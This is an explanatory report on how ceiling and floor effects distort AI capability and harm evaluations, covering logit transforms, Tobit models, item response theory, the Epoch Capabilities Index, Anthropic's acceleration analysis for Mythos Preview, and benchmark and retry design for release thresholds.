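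In capability evaluations, Anthropic often reports the highest score from several versions of a model or several attempts. This is a good choice for ruling out a dangerous capability, since a dangerous model needs to succeed only once. But the expected maximum rises with the number of attempts, so the same threshold is harder to stay below with five attempts than with one. If a developer changes the number of attempts between models, a new model can land on the other side of the threshold from its predecessor even if the two are equally capable.

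## Statistical corrections and test designs that recover information beyond a bound

An evaluator whose scores bunch near a limit can reanalyse those scores or collect better ones. Reanalysis needs no new testing, but it requires an assumption about the part of the scale beyond the limit. If the release threshold lies there, the decision depends on that assumption.

### Transforming the scores

The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), undoes the logistic curve, so in example A the logits of the harm scores are normal, like θ. Estimating the 99th percentile as the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations gave 0.395 on the raw scores. On the logits, the same method gives 0.13, which converts back to the correct score of 0.53. With a limit of 0.45, the developer would now hold the model back.

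The shortcut works here only because θ is normally distributed. For the earlier mixture of 95% ordinary requests and 5% deliberate attacks, it gives a 99th percentile of 0.39 even with logits, while the true value is 0.81. The logit removes the skew that the curve adds, but not skew in θ itself.

Developers rarely need the logit transformation to apply a percentile rule. They can sort the individual scores if they have them, and a published mean and standard deviation alone can't simply be converted to logits. The transformation is more useful for comparing averages.

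The logit of exactly 0% or 100% is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong ones. A model with 100 right answers out of 100 then gets a logit of 5.30, and a model with 99 gets 4.19. Adding 0.1 instead gives 6.91 and 4.50, which widens the gap between the models from 1.1 to 2.4. Converting a confidence bound to a logit is safer. A perfect score on 100 questions gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 97.0% on the pass rate, which is a logit of 3.5, but it gives no upper bound.

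Šimkovic and Träuble used simulations to compare common statistical tests on scores with increasingly strong ceiling and floor effects. Stronger effects generally increased both bias and uncertainty. In some cases, though, the results became more certain as they became more biased, which is more dangerous for a decision than an uncertain result.

The tests worked best on transformed data, if the transformation suited the distribution. The logit worked well for scores with limits at both ends (a beta distribution), and the logarithm worked well for scores with only a lower limit (gamma and beta prime distributions). For scores with few possible values, rank-based tests did best, although a model designed for the type of limit could do better. The trimmed t-test, which drops the most extreme scores before comparing averages, did poorly.

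The bias also affected equivalence tests, which researchers use to show that two groups differ by less than a set margin. A developer might use one to argue that a new model is no more harmful than the old one. If 0.1% of the old model's answers are harmful and 1% of the new model's are, the difference is well within a margin of two percentage points, even though the new model gives harmful answers ten times as often. The two rates are 2.3 units apart on the logit scale.

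Analysts seldom know in advance which distribution their scores come from. Šimkovic and Träuble therefore recommend calibration studies to establish how a measure behaves near its limits before analysts choose a statistical method.

### Modelling the capped scores

No transformation can separate scores that have the same value. The Tobit model, which the economist James Tobin introduced for data with limits, takes a score at the cap to mean "at least this much". If the uncapped values are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the cap is c, the likelihood of a set of scores y is

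L = ∏ (1/σ) φ((y − μ)/σ) for scores below c × ∏ [1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)] for scores equal to c

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. A score below the cap contributes the height of the curve at that score to L, while a score at the cap contributes the area beyond the cap. The analyst chooses the μ and σ that maximize L, or combines L with prior assumptions in a Bayesian analysis.

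Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, tested this approach on simulated participants who each took a test twice, with the true average rising by half a standard deviation. The table shows the average error in the estimated rise with 50 participants and equal spreads on both occasions.

| First-test scores at the cap | Usual estimate | Tobit, maximum likelihood | Tobit, Bayesian |
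|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −13.9% | +1.7% | +2.2% |
| 20% | −27.7% | +0.3% | +3.0% |
| 30% | −38.2% | +2.4% | +7.7% |

The usual estimate of the difference between the two sets of scores is too small because the cap removes more from the higher set. When 10% of the scores in the lower set are at the cap, about 22% of those in the higher set are.

Unequal spreads cause a worse error. When the true averages were equal but the second set of scores had 1.5 times the standard deviation, the cap lowered the second average more. With 30% of the first scores at the cap, the usual test wrongly reported a difference in 23% of simulations with 50 participants and 99% of those with 500, instead of the intended 5%. The Tobit estimates had about the intended error rate. If the scores measured harm, the model with the wider spread would look less harmful on average even though it gave the most severe answers,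 and testing more prompts would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

The correction can also change a conclusion drawn from real data. Wang and Li reanalysed the scores of 96 young adults who tried to recall a list of 12 words on two occasions. On the first, 33% remembered all 12 words, and on the second, 42% did. The usual test gave a rise of 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), while the Tobit model gave a significant rise of 0.38 words (p = 0.045). But the Tobit estimate only makes sense if people with perfect scores could have remembered more than 12 words from a longer list, and the data do not test that assumption.

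In the simulations, the uncapped values were normal, as the Tobit model assumes. Wang and Li acknowledge that the estimates may be inaccurate if the values are not normal. This is a serious weakness for a release decision about the tail, as example B can illustrate. Severity in that example is normal and capped at 1. With enough data, the Tobit model recovers the right mean and standard deviation and puts the 99th percentile at 2.33. If the limit is 2, the developer correctly withholds release.

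Suppose the severities below the cap stay the same but those above it are spread evenly between 1 and 1.5. The 99th percentile is 1.47, and the model should pass. If instead the severities above the cap exceed it by 2 on average, with an exponential tail, the 99th percentile is 6.5. All three cases produce exactly the same capped scores, so the Tobit estimate of the 99th percentile is 2.33 each time, however many answers the developer collects. The developer can use the scores below the cap to check whether a normal curve fits that part of the distribution, but not whether it fits the part above the cap.

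The Tobit model therefore works well for comparing averages but poorly for a percentile rule with a limit above the cap, because its answer there comes from the assumed normal distribution.

Even for averages, the analyst must apply the model to the right quantity. In *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, Sayers, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020) simulated hip patients' scores, on a scale from 0 to 48, before and after surgery. In one scenario, heavier patients started with lower scores, but weight had no effect on improvement. The usual comparison of improvements showed heavier patients gaining 1.1 points more per weight category, because lighter patients reached the maximum more often. A simple Tobit model of the improvements showed heavier patients gaining 0.7 points less per category. This model failed because improvements have no common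 cap. A patient who starts at 10 can gain 38 points, while one who starts at 40 can gain only 8.

A multilevel Tobit model, which estimates each patient's own starting point and rate of change, gave the correct answer of almost exactly zero, but it needed three measurements per patient. The real records of 162,513 patients had only two each, so Sayers and colleagues had to assume a value for the measurement error. They concluded that the data did not support restricting hip replacements by body mass index, as some health organisations had proposed. An AI developer faces the same problem when comparing how much a new safeguard reduces harm scores for different kinds of request, since the kinds that began near zero have little room to improve.

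### Item response theory

The corrections so far use only the scores. Item response theory also uses the difficulty of the questions, so two models with the same number of right answers can get different ability estimates if they answered different questions correctly. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes an early use of the theory for AI, which treats tasks such as video games as the questions and AI systems as the test-takers.

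The two-parameter logistic model is the curve already used for single questions: the chance of passing question j is P_j(θ) = σ(a_j(θ − b_j)), with difficulty b_j and discrimination a_j. Write y_j = 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the difficulties and discriminations are known, the most likely ability is the θ that solves

Σ a_j(y_j − P_j(θ)) = 0

If the model passes every question, every term in the likelihood equation is a_j(1 − P_j(θ)). With positive discriminations, each term is above zero because P_j never reaches 1, so the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows and no finite θ solves the equation. On 40 questions with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with θ = 4 has a 48% chance of a perfect score, one with θ = 6 has a 91% chance, and one with θ = 8 has a 99% chance. A perfect score on these questions gives a 95% lower bound on θ of about 2.55 and no upper bound.

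Software often avoids the infinite estimate by adding a prior distribution for θ, which pulls the estimate towards the middle. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability after a perfect score on these 40 questions is 2.65. Raising the prior's standard deviation to 2 changes that estimate to 3.73. A reader who saw either number in a table of abilities could not tell that the analyst's choice of prior had largely determined it.

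The model above is for pass-or-fail questions. For scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, Li and Shin's *An Extended Two-parameter Logistic Item Response Model to Handle Continuous Responses* replaces the two outcomes with a beta distribution and adds a precision parameter. This could suit a harm classifier's scores, but scores of exactly 0 or 1 would need separate treatment because a beta distribution gives no probability to any single value.

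### Combining many benchmarks

Because item response theory puts questions and models on one scale, it can compare models that took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this for whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which models the score of model m on benchmark b as

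score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the values that minimised the squared errors plus a small penalty on large parameters. To fix the scale, they set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

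The method extends the scale by relying on benchmarks where a model's scores are not near a limit. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 4, both with a slope of 1. Models with capabilities of 4 and 5 should score 98.2% and 99.3% on the easy benchmark, a gap of 1.1 points, and 50% and 73% on the hard one, a gap of 23 points. Because the method fits squared errors, the larger gap counts about 400 times as much as the smaller one, so the hard benchmark largely determines the two models' estimates.

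Epoch AI now rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The newer version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, combines item response theory with Bayesian modelling to include uncertainty. The scale has no maximum, but the index can still have a ceiling effect. If a model scored 100% on every benchmark, the squared errors would keep shrinking as its estimated capability rose, and only the penalty or the prior would keep the estimate finite.

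Ho and colleagues think the method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the hardest new benchmarks, because almost all the models tested score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. The main formula also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100% on every benchmark, but random guessing raises the floor of some and wrong answer keys lower the ceiling of others.

A single overall index also hides differences between skills. Claude models scored higher than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. This is a problem for any rule about a specific danger, because a model can be exceptionally good at hacking and still have an ordinary overall index. An index for one field suits such a rule better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines cybersecurity tests into such an index and puts Anthropic's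 Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

Epoch AI states that an absolute value on the index has no meaning by itself, so a fixed threshold of, say, 160 would need separate evidence that dangerous models score above it and harmless ones below. Epoch AI also refits all the values together when new results arrive, so a model near the threshold could cross it without being changed or retested. A developer who wants a stable rule should fix the list of benchmarks and the fitted parameters along with the threshold.

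### Anthropic's version of the index

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built its own version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It used the index to look for acceleration, because its policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. It fitted one straight line to its best models up to a chosen date and another to its best models after that date, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date chosen.

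This range includes values above and below 2. The uncertainty about Mythos Preview was also large, because most of the benchmarks were below the model's level. Anthropic calculated its error bars by repeatedly refitting the index to a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method measures how much the result depends on which existing benchmarks are included, but not how harder benchmarks would have affected it.

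The method can also find acceleration where there is none. When Ho and colleagues applied a similar test to simulated data with steady progress, it wrongly reported a doubling in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using it to flag possible acceleration for investigation, not as proof. On real data up to 2025, they found a ratio of 1.95, which is too close to their threshold of 2 to tell whether a doubling occurred.

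The index showed that something had changed, but Anthropic used evidence other than the ratio to decide that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold. It attributed the faster progress to human research, based on interviews with the staff involved. It also estimated that AI assistance made its staff about four times as productive but less than doubled overall progress, partly because computing power also limits research. Much of this evidence is confidential.

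The index remained in use after that. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, it supported Anthropic's view that Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, while the tests of autonomous research were still fully saturated.

### Choosing the difficulty of the questions

Ho and colleagues' fit usually takes a few seconds, whereas experts can take months to write and check new test questions. But the fit relies on an assumption about what lies beyond the test's ceiling or floor, and only new measurements can replace that assumption.

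*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the main choice in designing a 1,000-question test, which is how much the questions should vary in difficulty. A test whose questions have similar difficulty is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level and insensitive elsewhere, while a test with widely varying difficulty covers a wider range less precisely. The table gives the approximate standard error of a model's estimated ability for three such tests, assuming a discrimination of 1 and no guessing.

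| Difficulty of the 1,000 questions | Standard error at θ = 0 | Standard error at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Spread evenly from −5 to 5 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| All 8 | 1.7 | 0.24 |

For a release rule with a single threshold, the best design concentrates question difficulty near the threshold, because the developer only needs to know which side of it the model is on. A spread of difficulties is better for tracking progress over several years.

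The last row shows how a harder test can replace a ceiling effect with a floor effect. For a model with θ = 4, a question four units too hard gives exactly as little information as one four units too easy, so switching from the easy test to the hard one doesn't make the estimate more precise. If the hard test is multiple choice with four options and the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, the standard error at θ = 4 rises from 0.24 to about 1.05. Questions that require a written answer avoid most of this increase.

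*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 recommended practices. One practice is to report the score's floor and ceiling, along with human performance and the result of random guessing. A developer can then see how much room remains above the best model before setting a threshold. The paper also recommends that benchmarks reliably detect an improvement of 1%.

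At 50% accuracy, a difference of one percentage point between two models takes about 19,000 independent questions to reach 1.96 standard errors, compared with about 1,100 between 98% and 99%. However, adding questions does not fix clipped scores or errors in the answer key.

New questions also become outdated. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. Reuel and colleagues note that repeatedly changing a benchmark's questions may slow saturation but makes results harder to compare over time. Keeping some old questions in each new version reduces this problem, because item response theory can use the shared questions to put both versions on one scale. Shared questions that are too easy or too hard for the models that connect the two versions provide almost no link.

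### Measuring time, attempts and reliability

If every model completes a task, the evaluator can record how long each one took. These times have no upper limit unless the evaluator sets a deadline, which clips all unfinished attempts to the same value. The analyst can then treat the clipped times as minimums, as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients who are still alive at the end of a study. But a faster model isn't necessarily more dangerous, so a threshold on speed needs its own justification.

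Counting the attempts before a model's first harmful answer can reveal differences between models that a single answer would not. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 100 attempts on average, and another does so once in 10,000. The first model has a 50% chance of failing within 69 attempts, and the second reaches the same chance after about 6,900. If the evaluator stops at 1,000 attempts, the first model will almost certainly have failed, while the second will have about a 90% chance of having given no harmful answers.

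Evaluators can also move scores away from the ceiling by counting a task as solved only if the model succeeds in several runs in a row. If each run is independent and has the same chance of success on every task, requiring ten successes lowers one model's score from 98% to 82% and another's from 99% to 90%. The gap between them looks almost nine times as large, but most of the gain in precision comes from the additional runs. With 1,000 tasks and ten runs of each, the two models are about 5.7 standard errors apart under the stricter rule and 5.8 if the evaluator averages all the runs.

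The stricter rule is more informative when the failures are unevenly distributed. Suppose two models both have a plain average of 98%. Under the stricter rule, a model that always fails the same 2% of tasks and always solves the rest still scores 98%, while one that fails each task 2% of the time drops to 82%. The difference matters for a safeguard that has to work every time.

Even this measure can reach its ceiling. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its Cybench runs, which gives a 95% lower bound of 99.1% on its average success rate for those challenges. Scoring the same runs more strictly could not show how much harder a challenge the model could solve.

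Requiring repeated success is also the wrong choice for ruling out a dangerous capability, because one success is enough to do harm. A model that completes an attack in half its attempts would succeed ten times in a row only 0.1% of the time, so it would appear almost harmless.
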